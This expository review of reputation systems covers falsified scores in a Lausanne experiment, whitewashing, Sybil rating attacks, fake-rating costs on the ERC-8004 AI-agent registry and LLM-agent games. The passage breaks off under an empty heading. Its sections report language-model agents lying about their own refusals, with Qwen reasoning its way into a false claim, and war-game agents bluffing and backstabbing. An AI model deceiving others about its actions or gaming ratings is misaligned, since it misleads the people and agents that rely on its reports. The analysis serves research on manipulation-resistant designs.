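*Cooperation Survives and Cheating Pays in a Dynamic Network Structure* (Antonioni, Sánchez and Tomassini, 2016) describes an experiment in which people could pay a fee to falsify their own records. In Lausanne, 140 students in groups of 20 played 30 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Each student started with four neighbours and chose one action per round towards all their neighbours. A player earned 7 points when both cooperated, 10 for defecting against a cooperator, and nothing otherwise.

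Each student had a score equal to the number of times they had cooperated in the last five rounds. After choosing an action, students could drop a neighbour, offer a link to a stranger, and accept or reject offers. They knew only the other person's score, so a low score meant losing partners.

Sixty students played with true scores. The other 80 could spend 4 points to raise their displayed score by one for a single round. They knew everyone in their group could do the same, but not who had done so.

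The price was low enough to make forgery worthwhile. With four cooperating neighbours, a cooperator earns 28 points a round and a defector 40. A defector with a true score of 1 can display a 3 for 8 points and still end up 4 points ahead of a cooperator. In a pilot session, each added unit of score cost 9 points, so the same forgery would have cost 18, and very few players bought any. A forged public record is most valuable to an agent that deals with many others, because each additional cooperating neighbour adds 3 points to the gain from defecting while the price of the forgery stays the same.

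About 60% of the students who could buy points bought fewer than half a point per round on average. Antonioni and colleagues call these students reliable and the rest cheaters, though they admit the cutoff is somewhat arbitrary. Cheaters mostly bought points when their true score was 0 or 1, and they usually aimed for a displayed score of about 3, which was enough to keep their neighbours. They cooperated much less than reliable players, but the two groups' displayed scores were statistically indistinguishable.

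Even after paying for their forgeries, cheaters earned about as much as students in the groups with true scores, while reliable players earned less. The students chose whether to cheat, and cheaters also defected more, so the gap in earnings between cheaters and reliable players reflects defection and forgery together, not the effect of buying points alone. The Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 to 1, was 0.370 when scores could be false and 0.271 when they could not.

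Overall cooperation was similar whether or not students could falsify their scores, starting at about 60% and ending at about 50%. True scores at the end did not differ significantly either. This was partly because reliable players cooperated somewhat more than students in the true-score groups, which offset the cheaters' defections. The scores also remained informative, since most students rarely falsified theirs and a purchased false score lasted only one round. Students dropped neighbours about equally often in both conditions, but accepted fewer new partners when scores could be false. With only seven groups, the experiment could easily have missed a modest fall in cooperation.

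Two years later, Lozano, Antonioni and colleagues (2018) tested whether the pattern would hold in larger groups and longer games. In *Cooperation on dynamic networks within an uncertain reputation environment*, they simulated agents whose rules they had fitted to the students' behaviour in the earlier experiment. With 500 agents and 100 rounds, cooperation remained stable, and cheaters still cooperated less than the others.

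The simulation is weaker confirmation than it sounds, because Lozano and colleagues fixed half the agents as cheaters from the start and payoffs had no influence on what any agent did. Reliable agents could not start copying cheaters who earned more, which is the most obvious way for cooperation to collapse over a longer period. The simulation shows that the students' habits, if they never changed, would sustain cooperation in a larger group.

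### When a new name is cheaper than repair

An agent whitewashes by abandoning an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one, which does not require falsifying anything. Whether this benefits the agent depends on how long it would take to recover its reputation honestly and how the community treats newcomers.

Suppose a marketplace shows the share of a seller's ratings that are good. Buyers pay full price to sellers who have at least five ratings and a score of 80% or more, and they pay 2 less to everyone else. A seller with 10 good and 10 bad ratings needs 30 good ones in a row to recover, because (10 + 30)/(20 + 30) = 0.8. Repairing the record therefore costs 30 × 2 = 60 in discounts. The seller needs only five good ratings under a new name, which cost 5 × 2 = 10 in discounts. Switching is therefore cheaper if the seller can get a new name for less than 50.

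Now suppose only the last ten ratings count. Even a seller whose last ten were all bad can recover with eight good ones, at a cost of 16, so a new name is worth buying only if it costs less than 6. A short memory discourages whitewashing, but it does so by letting sellers recover cheaply from misconduct.

In either case, an agent never loses more from a ruined record than it would lose by starting again. The patient agent of the earlier section had a clean record worth 19.4. If taking a new name and waiting to be trusted reduced its payoff by only 3, it would betray a partner whenever doing so gained it more than 3.

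### Why free names make newcomers suspect

A community can respond by making it less attractive to be new. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, showed that if names are free, some mistreatment of newcomers is unavoidable. Van Deursen's seminar slides of the same title lay out their model.

In each round, players meet at random and play a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 and the other player loses 1. A share α of the players leaves after each round, and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the past actions taken under each name, but a player can take a new name at any time.

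If names were permanent, the community could welcome newcomers and punish only offenders. A defector gains 1, but in the next round it has to cooperate while its partner defects, so it gets −1 instead of 1. This loss of 2 deters anyone likely to still be playing in the next round. If new names are free, the offender can return as a newcomer and earn the usual 1, so it can cheat in every round without being punished.

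Players can close this loophole by all defecting permanently as soon as anyone defects. The offender then gains nothing from taking a new name, but a single malicious player or honest mistake ends cooperation for everyone.

The alternative is to make newcomers accept some exploitation. Established players cooperate with one another but defect against newcomers with probability d. A newcomer meets an established player with probability 1 − α and loses 2 each time it is exploited, so it expects to earn 1 − 2d(1 − α). An established player gains an extra 1 when it exploits a newcomer, so it expects 1 + dα, which is d(2 − α) more than a newcomer expects.

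A player who defects and changes its name gains 1 now and loses this difference in the next round, provided it stays that long, which has probability 1 − α. In a large population where mistakes are rare, the smallest d that deters it is therefore

d = 1/[(1 − α)(2 − α)].

Each time an established player exploits a newcomer, the pair earns a total of 1 instead of 2. This lowers the average payoff per player per round from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α).

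| Players replaced each round | How often established players must exploit newcomers | Average payoff lost |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 54% | 3% |
| 10% | 58% | 5% |
| 20% | 69% | 11% |

Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium sustains significantly more cooperation than this one. The loss of cooperation is small when players stay for a long time, but much larger when they stay only briefly. Players also treat honest newcomers as badly as returning cheats, because they can't tell the two apart.

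An entry fee can replace the dues. According to van Deursen's slides, the fee restores full cooperation because it makes a new name expensive without anybody having to defect. But a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat may keep out honest players with little money. Paying the proceeds back to the players gives them a reason to stay too long so that they can collect.

### How fake ratings move an average

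An agent with several identities can also use them together to rate itself, which is called a Sybil attack. Separate agents can raise their ratings by praising one another, and agents can use either method to slander a rival. Unlike the false gossip described in the previous section, these reports directly change a public rating.

The table shows the effect on an average score from 0 to 100.

| Attack | Genuine ratings | False ratings | New average |
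|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise through extra identities | 20, averaging 70 | 10 ratings of 100 | 80 |
| Self-praise, larger attack | 20, averaging 70 | 40 ratings of 100 | 90 |
| Self-praise by a near-newcomer | 2, averaging 70 | 4 ratings of 100 | 90 |
| Mutual praise among five colluders | 20 each, averaging 70 | 4 ratings of 100 each | 75 |
| Slander of a rival | 20, averaging 90 | 6 ratings of 0 | 69 |

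An agent with n genuine ratings averaging m out of 100 needs n(τ − m)/(100 − τ) fake perfect ratings, rounded up, to raise its average to τ. This number is proportional to n, so a long record offers some protection against fake ratings, while a short one offers almost none.

Near the top of the scale, it takes far fewer false ratings to lower a rival's score than to raise one's own. Raising a score of 70 to 90 takes 40 false ratings, but lowering a 90 to below 70 takes only six, because a zero is much further from 90 than a perfect rating is. If buyers choose the highest score, an agent that wants to overtake a well-regarded rival may do better to attack the rival than to promote itself.

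Mutual praise is slower, since each member of a group of five receives only four ratings if everyone rates everyone else once. In a group of 20, each receives 19, which raises the average in the table from 70 to about 85. This collusion is also hard to identify from the ratings alone, because two honest firms that trade regularly with each other will leave the same pattern of mutual approval.

All of this assumes that the system limits how high or low a rating can be. Without such limits, a single rating of 490 has the same effect as the 40 perfect ratings in the second row.

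### Ratings in a public registry of AI agents

ERC-8004, a protocol that went live in January 2026, gives AI agents public identities and feedback records on a blockchain so that they can assess strangers without a central platform. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected ERC-8004 records from Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base up to 13 May 2026 and found 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 pieces of feedback. Registrations have continued to grow quickly. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) put the number of agent identities in blockchain-based markets at more than 550,000 by October.

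Most of these identities are placeholders. Only 3% of the agents on Ethereum, 4% on BSC and 15% on Base had both a valid registration file and a declared service. Each identity is a token that its owner can transfer, and feedback is attached to the identity, so in principle an agent could buy someone else's good record. An agent could also leave a bad record behind by moving to another blockchain. Among 159 agents with feedback on both BSC and Base, Xiong and colleagues found no significant correlation between their scores on the two blockchains.

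The protocol's only rule against self-promotion stops an agent's owner or operator from rating it. The rule applies to blockchain addresses, so an owner can get round it by opening another address. Reviewers also do not have to show that they ever dealt with the agent, and at least 98.7% of the feedback on each chain had neither a payment proof nor a link to a task. The existing proofs are unverified. On Base, the researchers flagged 93% of the feedback with a payment proof, the same share as for feedback without any evidence.

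Xiong and colleagues looked for Sybil reviewers by tracing where their funds came from. Every address needs some of the blockchain's own currency to pay transaction fees, and somebody has to send the first payment. They identified each reviewer's first funder, then that funder's first funder, and so on. They flagged reviewers whose funding came from the same source, then recalculated agents' scores without their feedback.

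| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with feedback | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged | 74% | 59% | 91% |
| Feedback flagged | 41% | 96% | 93% |
| Rated agents with flagged feedback | 26% | 81% | 96% |
| Rated agents with no other feedback | 16% | 78% | 87% |
| Median score change after removal | −11.0 | +9.1 | +0.2 |

The last row covers only agents that still had feedback once the flagged reviewers were excluded. Most agents on BSC and Base did not, so a buyer who ignored those reviewers would have no feedback to go on.

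Scores were most inflated on Ethereum, among agents with a valid file and a declared service. Of the 253 such agents with ratings, 205 (81%) had received flagged feedback. Removing that feedback left 61 of them with no score and lowered the median score of the other 144 by 15.9 points. On BSC, the overall share of affected agents was also 81%, but removing the flagged feedback raised the median score.

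Xiong and colleagues conclude that attackers on Ethereum concentrate on the agents that buyers are most likely to choose. Among working agents, 61% of feedback was flagged, compared with 41% for all rated agents on Ethereum. Working agents may also get more reviews, which would make each of them more likely to have at least one flagged, but this can't fully explain the pattern because the share of feedback flagged was higher too.

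### How far the flags can be trusted

Xiong and colleagues report no error rate for their method. Accounts with the same first funder may have different owners, since a cryptocurrency exchange can be the first to fund thousands of unrelated customers, and a company may pay the first fees for all its users. Zhang and colleagues describe the flagged reviewers more cautiously, as participants in "candidate coordinated campaigns".

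A few errors could greatly change some of the figures. On BSC, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 of the 29,444 pieces of feedback. If these reviewers were independent, the share of feedback flagged would fall from 96% to 22%. The share of rated agents with flagged feedback would fall only from 81% to no lower than 74%, because the group rated just 312 agents.

This group was probably coordinated, since it wrote 6,295 ratings in its busiest 24 hours and 73% of its scores were exactly 70. But it may not have been deceptive. An automated service that rates agents through several addresses would produce a similar pattern, and 70 is an odd score to choose for anyone trying to promote an agent. BSC scores also rose after the group's ratings were removed, which is hard to reconcile with self-praise but could fit slander or mass-produced filler.

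Other cases look more deliberate. On Ethereum, nine addresses with the same funder wrote 90 ratings of three agents, and 89% of the scores were 100. On Base, one operator funded 80 addresses through a smart contract (a program that runs on the blockchain). Each address gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the addresses never made another transaction.

The main method ignores smart contracts as funders, so it would not have linked these 80 addresses. It can also miss an operator who funds each address from a different source. Missed Sybils make the reported shares too low, and unrelated reviewers with a common funder make them too high. The size of either error is unknown.

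The changes in scores are also hard to interpret because reviewers can attach any label and any number to their feedback, and the average mixes them all. If an agent has a flagged quality rating of 100 and an unflagged 1 that means "yes, the agent is reachable", removing the flagged rating lowers its average from 50.5 to 1, even if both reviewers told the truth. The fall of 15.9 points may therefore partly reflect a change in what the remaining feedback measures.

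### The price of a trusted score

Errors in flagging do not affect the cost of manipulation, which Xiong and colleagues calculated from transaction fees and existing ratings. They set the threshold for trust at a score of 90 and considered only feedback that appeared to use a scale from 0 to 100. On each chain, the median agent could reach 90 with one more rating of 100, and between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer. The median fee for a rating was $0.0027 on Base, $0.0042 on BSC and $0.055 on Ethereum.

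Manipulation is cheap partly because agents have few ratings, an average of only two on Ethereum. But a longer record does not protect an agent from extreme ratings, because the protocol accepts values from −10³⁸ to 10³⁸. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to about zero.

On Base, the median agent with traceable payments had received $0.70, or 259 times the cost of the rating. This ratio overstates the return on an attack because it counts an agent's receipts rather than the profit from faking its score. Still, a forger that pays a quarter of a cent needs very little extra business to make a profit. A rating on the blockchain also stays in the record unless its author revokes it, so the forger doesn't have to pay again in every round, as the students in Lausanne did.

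The estimates leave out the cost of setting up a new address, and they apply to buyers who take a plain average of all feedback. The protocol's specification advises against doing that and lets buyers decide which reviewers to count. Other services are supposed to rate the reviewers, but Xiong and colleagues found none in place. They did not measure whether anyone lost money by trusting a manipulated score.

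### One seller behind many names

A simulation can measure the harm to buyers directly, because the researchers know which sellers are frauds. In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) had language models trade used cars. Twelve sellers and twelve buyers traded for 50 rounds, and one deceptive agent controlled 3, 6 or 9 of the sellers. Each of its cars was in poor condition and worth $5,000 to a buyer, but it advertised them as better and wrote in a different style for each seller it controlled.

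Buyers saw up to five random listings per round, each with a description, a price and usually the seller's reputation. After a purchase they could vote the seller up or down, and a seller's reputation was the share of upvotes among its last ten votes. When an identity's reputation fell below 0.3, the deceptive agent retired it and opened a new one with a reputation of 0.8. This combined a Sybil attack with whitewashing, although the agent's identities did not rate one another. Karten and colleagues built the retirement rule into the simulation, so the results show how much damage the strategy does but not whether a model would think of it.

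The deceptive agent took less than 5% of revenue when it used three fraudulent identities, whichever of three leading models played the buyers. When it used nine, it took between 10% and 17%. This was far below its 75% share of the sellers, so the buyers avoided most of the fraud. But they also traded less, making about 6 bids per round instead of 10. Some of that decline would have occurred even if buyers had recognised every fraud, because only three sellers were honest.

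Reputation scores clearly separated honest sellers, who stayed close to 1, from fraudulent identities, which sank to between 0.4 and 0.5, but buyers did not use the difference systematically. A buyer could have avoided nearly all the fraud by refusing anyone at or below 0.8, but would then also have refused every honest newcomer. Friedman and Resnick described this dilemma, and in this market a single agent could create as many newcomers as it liked.

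Karten and colleagues tried two defences. In the first, they gave buyers a prompt with the usual price range for each level of quality, a warning that some sellers lie, and instructions to weigh the description against the seller's reputation and the buyer's own past purchases. With six fraudulent identities and Gemini 3 Flash as the buyer, the prompt cut the deceptive agent's share of revenue by about 30% without reducing trade much. Buyers went from large losses to nearly breaking even.

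The second was to train a small open-weight model, Qwen 3.5 9B, by reinforcement learning. It played one buyer among eleven untrained copies and earned rewards for detecting fraud, for making good purchases and for the health of the market. As it improved, the number of fraudulent identities rose from three to about seven. Its detection rate rose from 88% to 92%, and by the end it bought from fraudulent sellers 11% of the time.

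The improvement is small, given that the detection rate moved between 87% and 95% during training. Keeping the rate steady as fraud became more common may matter more. The trained buyer was also cautious towards honest sellers, with a purchase rate between 17% and 33%. The deceptive agent never learned in response. A real one could study which listings the trained buyer rejected and change its prices or descriptions, needing little more than a new name to try again.

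## Experiments with language-model agents under deception

Researchers can build many of the attacks described so far into a game played by language models and watch how the other agents respond. Before every decision, each agent typically receives a prompt with the rules, its goal and whatever it is allowed to know about its partner's past conduct. A second prompt may ask the agent to report on someone else, and the program then shows that report to later agents. The model does not change during the game, so an agent can learn about the others only through its prompts. The researchers therefore control which kinds of deception are possible when they decide what the prompts include.

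Early experiments gave agents little opportunity to lie. In 2024, Vallinder and Hughes had language models play a donation game over several generations, with access to a central record of one another's interactions. Cooperation emerged, but according to an early draft by Zhu and colleagues, only with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and under favourable starting conditions. A year later, Ren and colleagues built RepuNet, in which agents rated one another from their own encounters and from gossip, then kept or cut their connections. This prevented cooperation from collapsing, but the researchers had included altruistic agents in the population and tested only GPT-4o mini.

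### A public log of signed reports

Zhu and colleagues used neither aid in ALIGN (Agentic Linguistic Gossip Network), the system behind their donation-game results described earlier. Only the donor and the recipient see what the donor did. The recipient then posts a message of up to 150 words, under its own name, to a log that every agent can read.

Each agent has two modules, both prompts to the same model. The action module decides whether to help. The gossip module picks one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism) and writes the message. Both modules receive the public log, the agent's own history and the notes it wrote to itself after earlier rounds. Messages do not directly change anyone's payoff, so a harsh report hurts a donor only if later donors act on it.

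The main test used nine agents, with b = 5 and c = 1. Every pair met once, for a total of 36 rounds, and each agent was the donor four times. Zhu and colleagues ran this game five times with each of eight models, so each percentage in the table below is based on 180 decisions. The last two columns come from a variant in which recipients could publish only a 0 or a 1.

| Model | No reports | ALIGN's messages | 0 or 1, meaning agreed | 0 or 1, no agreed meaning |
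|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 99% | 20% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% | 56% | 3% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% | 36% | 19% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% | 100% | 87% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 81% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 47% | 26% |

Messages raised cooperation with every model. The averages for Qwen and Gemini are less informative than they look, because their five runs differed about as much as possible. Some groups must have cooperated almost always and others hardly ever.

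The benefit was also less reliable in other games. In a simultaneous prisoner's dilemma with five agents, Gemini and LLaMA cooperated only 23% and 17% of the time, even with messages. In a market with six sellers and six buyers, customer reviews raised DeepSeek Reasoner's share of high-quality goods from 11% to 99%, but GPT-4o Mini's only from 0% to 13%. In an investment game, Kimi's agents never invested, with or without messages.

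### Does the wording matter?

Zhu and colleagues conclude that a one-bit signal cannot replace evaluative messages. Their results support this only when agents have no agreed way to read the signal. In that case, o4-mini fell from 98% to 20%. It wrote in its notes that a signal cannot bring future help if nobody knows how to interpret it.

Once the prompt explained that 1 was positive and 0 negative, four models cooperated at least as much as they did with full messages. The other four cooperated less, but each drop was at most about 1.2 times its standard error, so with five runs each, the drops could easily be due to chance. The agents mainly needed a shared understanding of what a report means, which ALIGN also provides by defining each tone in its prompts.

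Messages might still be useful under attack, because a listener can check the details of a story against other reports, while a single digit has no further details to check. This is a guess, since Zhu and colleagues report no attacks on the one-bit version.

### An agent that always defects

The simplest attack on ALIGN was a "greedy" agent that never helped and never published anything. Reasoning models criticized it in 92% of encounters, and chat models were milder. Agents helped it less often when it had 30 encounters than when it had eight. Zhu and colleagues plot these results on a scale that ends at 40%, so no model can have helped it much more often than that.

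This was enough to make defection unprofitable. In a fully cooperative group, an agent that helps earns b − c for each pair of turns, one as donor and one as recipient. A defector that others help with probability h earns hb. Defection therefore pays only if

h > 1 − c/b,

which is 80% at b = 5. The group could afford to be fooled quite often. At b = 1.25 the threshold would be only 20%, and some of these models might then have lost to the defector.

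A defector that refuses everyone is the easiest to catch, because every report on it agrees. The test included no agent that usually helped but refused when the temptation was large, and none that returned under a new name. With nine agents and no repeat meetings, each agent can have only eight encounters, so the longer test must have used a larger group or let pairs meet again. If pairs met again, some of the refusals were direct reciprocity.

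### Two colluders

Zhu and colleagues then introduced two attackers that always defected, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most models, the regular agents earned a higher average payoff than the attackers, apparently because they compared public reports, discounted invented criticism and stopped helping agents that kept defecting. The paper's text does not say which models lost to the attackers or why.

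However, two liars have little influence in a small group. Suppose two of nine agents collude in the basic game. A regular agent meets each colluder once and is the donor in about half of these meetings, so on average one of the four reports about it is false. The colluders meet each other only once, so only one of them can praise the other.

The table extends this calculation to more colluders. It assumes that donors believe one randomly chosen report about each recipient, which is a cruder rule than a good model would use. It also leaves out the bad reports that a misled donor would receive. Payoffs are for one turn as donor and one as recipient.

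| Colluders among nine agents | False reports about a regular agent | Regular agent's payoff if nobody lied | Regular agent's payoff with lies | Colluder's payoff with lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 3.0 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 38% | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 50% | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

Even credulous agents comfortably beat two colluding attackers, so a model's win against two is weak evidence that it can detect slander. When there are four colluders, the colluders win, and an attacker can easily go from two identities to four where agents can create new names at will.

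Comparing the regular agents' payoffs with the colluders' does not fully measure the harm. In the first row, the regular agents earn four times as much as the colluders, but the lies still reduce the regular agents' earnings by about a quarter. A better test would compare the regular agents' payoff with what they earn when the same two defectors stay silent.

### Donors who lie about themselves

In a further experiment, donors could publish their own account of their actions alongside the recipient's report. Each model chose whether to help and what to say about it, so the lies were unscripted. Zhu and colleagues measured honesty as the share of rounds in which the donor's account was true.

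The last column below is an estimate from their figures. It assumes that donors who helped said so, so every false account came from a donor who had refused.

| Model | Helped, no self-reports | Helped, with self-reports | True self-reports | Refusals that donors denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 100% | 100% | 100% | no refusals |
| o4-mini | 98% | 94% | 97% | about half |
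| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 73% | 22% | 49% | about 65% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 69% | 0% | 36% | 64% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 99% | 92% | 91% | nearly all |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 94% | 73% | 88% | about 45% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 94% | 15% | 15% | nearly all |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 71% | 90% | about a third |

Qwen, Kimi and LLaMA failed this test. LLaMA's result is the most striking, because it had cooperated 94% of the time when it could not give its own account of its actions. Qwen's notes show some planning before it refused to help in the first round and claimed that it had. It expected the recipient to contradict the claim, but reasoned that later agents might not know whom to believe and that nobody would punish it when it had no track record yet.

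Zhu and colleagues credit the stronger models with high honesty, but these models told few lies mainly because they rarely refused to help and so had little to hide. When o4-mini did refuse, it seems to have lied about half the time, though this estimate rests on only about ten refusals. GPT-4o Mini could have denied nearly every refusal and still scored 91% on honesty. The models rarely refused because they had an incentive to help, and these results give no reason to expect them to stay honest without it.

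Zhu and colleagues also argue that lying was short-sighted, since the models that lied ended up with lower payoffs. But they compare whole groups. When every agent in a group runs Qwen, everyone refuses and nobody gains anything. This comparison doesn't show what one such liar would earn among agents inclined to help, which is what matters to an agent deciding whether to lie.

The games also produced some unscripted false gossip about others. Gemini once praised a donor for cooperating when he had just refused, and Qwen condemned a donor who had just helped it and warned everyone to withhold help from him. Neither gained anything obvious by this, so these look more like mistakes than manipulation. Such errors were rare: in the donation game, agents praised donors who helped them in about 98% of cases with chat models and over 99% with reasoning models. Because ALIGN faced so few errors, its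 sustained cooperation is little evidence of how it would cope with many.

### Declared intentions in a war game

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) studies lies about an agent's future actions, whereas the lies considered so far concern past actions. The agents build industry and armies while drawing on a shared biosphere, and everyone loses if the biosphere runs out. Each turn, an agent can attack one neighbour. If the attacker has more military units than the target, both lose as many units as the target had, and the attacker takes up to one block of industry for each unit it has left. An attacker with five units that surprises a neighbour with two can take three blocks. If the neighbour has time to build one more unit, the attacker can take only two.

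Agents can declare their next attack, which gives them a reason to lie. A false threat may make a neighbour waste resources on defence, and naming the wrong target leaves the real one unprepared. The researchers can compare each declaration with the move that follows. In some runs, agents also received a record of how consistently their neighbours had kept to earlier declarations. This record is a reputation for honesty, whereas reputation in the donation game records how often someone helped.

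Agents deceived one another even when they had not been told they could lie. Explicit permission made deception more frequent, but the increase came mostly from bluffing and diversion rather than direct backstabbing. The record of past consistency reduced depletion of the biosphere. Telling agents its current state also reduced depletion, and lying fell too. Declarations lowered the risk of extinction without stopping the attacks, which suggests that the declarations carried some information despite the lies.

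An agent can break a declaration without having lied. It may sincerely announce an attack and then drop the plan when the situation changes, and a language model that reasons afresh each turn may be inconsistent. To tell these cases from lies, researchers would have to look at what the agent planned when it made the declaration.

The experimenters also deceived the agents by telling them that green energy would regenerate the biosphere, when it only slowed the losses. The game is therefore a poor guide to how much agents lie when they understand their situation, but it does show that models can be quite ready to mislead rivals without being told to.

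### Gossip among agents that learn

Agents trained by reinforcement learning could in principle discover attacks that nobody wrote into a prompt. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu (2026) trained such agents in two games. One was a prisoner's dilemma with randomly changing groups. The other was Harvest, in which agents gather apples that stop growing back in any area they strip bare.

Each agent rates every other agent from −1 to 1 and adjusts the rating after seeing good or bad conduct. It then averages its ratings with those of all agents within a certain distance. Ratings stay private if that distance is zero, and everyone shares one reputation if it is unlimited. The sharing distance affected cooperation in both games. In Harvest, sharing ratings raised rewards and made agents less aggressive and less likely to exhaust the apples.

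The agents in this system learn how to act, but they cannot learn to slander, because fixed rules determine what opinions they form and make them pass those opinions on honestly. Their reward also depends directly on their own reputation, whereas in the donation game a good reputation is valuable only because others respond to it.

Simple averaging would offer limited protection if agents could lie. If nine agents rate someone 0.8 and one liar reports −1, the average falls to 0.62. With four such liars among the ten, it falls to 0.08. Averaging gives a known liar as much weight as anyone else, while an ALIGN agent can see who wrote a report and decide to ignore it.

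How models judge others matters as well as the information they receive. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, extended the theory of assessment rules to groups that contribute to a common pool. Under the most robust rules they found, a player with a good reputation contributes when all the others are good and withholds when exactly one is bad. Language models became more punitive when they received more information about the others, but did not fully follow this pattern.

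Wei and colleagues did not test deception, but such strictness would make slander more damaging. If false reports give a tenth of good players a bad reputation, both of a player's partners will look good 81% of the time in a group of three, but all nine will look good only 39% of the time in a group of ten.

### Scripted attackers and helpful prompts

The attackers that ALIGN resisted followed a script in which they defected every time and kept to the same story, even after the others had stopped believing them. The deceptive seller in *Agent Bazaar* had a fixed rule for changing its name. A real attacker could read the public log, see which lies had worked, and behave well just long enough to regain trust. The self-report experiment comes closest to an unscripted attack, and three of the eight models did badly in it.

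The prompts in ALIGN helped the defenders by giving agents most of the argument for cooperating before they made a decision. The prompts told each donor that the recipient would publish a permanent message, visible to all future agents, which might affect how others treated the donor later. Recipients were told to judge whether the donor was trustworthy and to avoid being exploited. The prompts also asked agents to check whether a different action would raise their total payoff, and in the main runs they explained how to reason about equilibria.

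Zhu and colleagues tested how much the prompt mattered by removing parts of it. Without the explanation of equilibria, DeepSeek Reasoner and o4-mini still cooperated fully, but cooperation fell from 94% to 58% for LLaMA and from 73% to 46% for Kimi, and rose from 60% to 91% for Gemini. Without the agents' notes to themselves, Kimi and Qwen stopped cooperating altogether, while LLaMA's cooperation reached 100%. For the weaker models, a change in the instructions can matter as much as an attack. The notice about the permanent log stayed in place throughout, so these tests do not show whether even the best models would have taken reputation into account without it.

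All eight models date from 2024 and 2025, and much more capable ones are now in use. It is unclear whether this makes deception easier or harder to detect, because better models should be better both at spotting contradictions between reports and at writing lies that fit the other evidence. In ALIGN, the strongest reasoners cooperated most reliably in the open-ended game but mostly refused to cooperate when the game had a known end. If that pattern continues, stronger agents will be trustworthy where the reputation system rewards honesty and will find the situations where it does not.

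### Why lying ruined cooperation in 2016 but not in ALIGN

In the 2016 simulations by Számadó and colleagues, cooperation nearly always collapsed when a minority of agents lied. In ALIGN's groups, cooperation survived lying with most language models. The two systems treat false reports very differently, so these results may not conflict.

| | 2016 simulations | ALIGN |
|---|---|---|
| Whom a listener hears | One random speaker | Everyone who has reported |
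| A report that contradicts the listener's own experience | Replaces it | The listener can weigh both |
| Repeating what others said | Spreads lies through honest speakers | The log keeps the original reports |
| Number of liars | Drifts over up to 10,000 generations | Fixed, or chosen by the model, for 36 rounds |

In the 2016 model, honest players amplified lies by repeating them, whereas recipients in ALIGN report what they saw themselves. If 20% of the reports in the log are false, that share does not grow as agents read them, and it is well below the 40% that cooperation can tolerate at b = 5.

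The number of liars matters even more in the long run. Honesty gradually disappeared in the 2016 simulations because nothing rewarded it. ALIGN doesn't reward honesty either, but recipients mostly told the truth in these short games because the underlying models tend to, perhaps encouraged by the prompt.

ALIGN has no mechanism for restoring agents' tendency to report honestly if it weakens. That tendency could weaken as developers replace and retrain models and operators copy whichever agents earn most, and a 36-round test would be too short to show the decline.

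## Designing reputation systems that limit manipulation

ALIGN relies on agents that already tend to report honestly. A system open to agents without this tendency needs rules that make manipulation unprofitable. Designers can intervene when an agent acts, when observers judge the act, when they report on it, or when someone opens a new account. A measure at one of these points usually leaves the others unprotected, and nearly every measure burdens honest agents.

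### Auditing a random sample of acts

Random audits limit hypocrisy, in which an agent helps in public and refuses in private. An inspector picks some private acts afterwards, finds out what happened and publishes the result. If others already see a private act with probability q₀, auditing a share a of private acts raises that probability to

q = q₀ + (1 − q₀)a.

The observability thresholds of Ohtsuki and colleagues and of Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta then set the audit rate. For instance, an honest population stays honest if b/c > q̄/q, which is equivalent to q > p/(b/c − 1 + p), where p is the share of interactions that are public. The table assumes b/c = 5, p = 0.8 and q₀ = 0.1. Its last two rows use the stricter model, in which undiscovered cheating is counted as good conduct.

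| Aim | Chance of discovery needed | Audit rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| Keep honest agents honest | 17% | 7% |
| Let honest newcomers displace hypocrites | 21% | 12% |
| Stop cheating before it starts | 20% | 11% |
| Stop cheating when 20% of acts are already cheats | 25% | 17% |

Preserving honesty takes fewer audits than restoring it, so an operator who doesn't know how common cheating is should start with a high audit rate. If an audit costs 10, auditing 17% of private interactions costs an average of 1.7 per interaction, which comes out of the surplus of 4 from each act of help.

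These rates deter only ordinary refusals. If an agent's reputation is worth 19.4, deterring a cheat that gains 10 requires a 52% chance of discovery (10/19.4), and no audit rate deters one that gains 25. Audits should therefore concentrate on large transactions.

Theory gives some support for sampling. Kim and Murase (2025), in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, show that observing only a random share of acts does not change the conditions for cooperation when reputations are public and unseen acts leave them unchanged. A refusal to cooperate is less likely to damage a reputation, but any damage lasts longer.

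However, nothing offsets the loss when people can't look up a recipient's reputation. An operator with a limited budget should therefore prioritize reliable access to the record over recording every act. Sampling is also less effective if agents leave soon or can tell which acts observers will see. For example, an audit on a predictable schedule deters misconduct only on the days when agents expect it.

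### Replacing good and bad with graded scores

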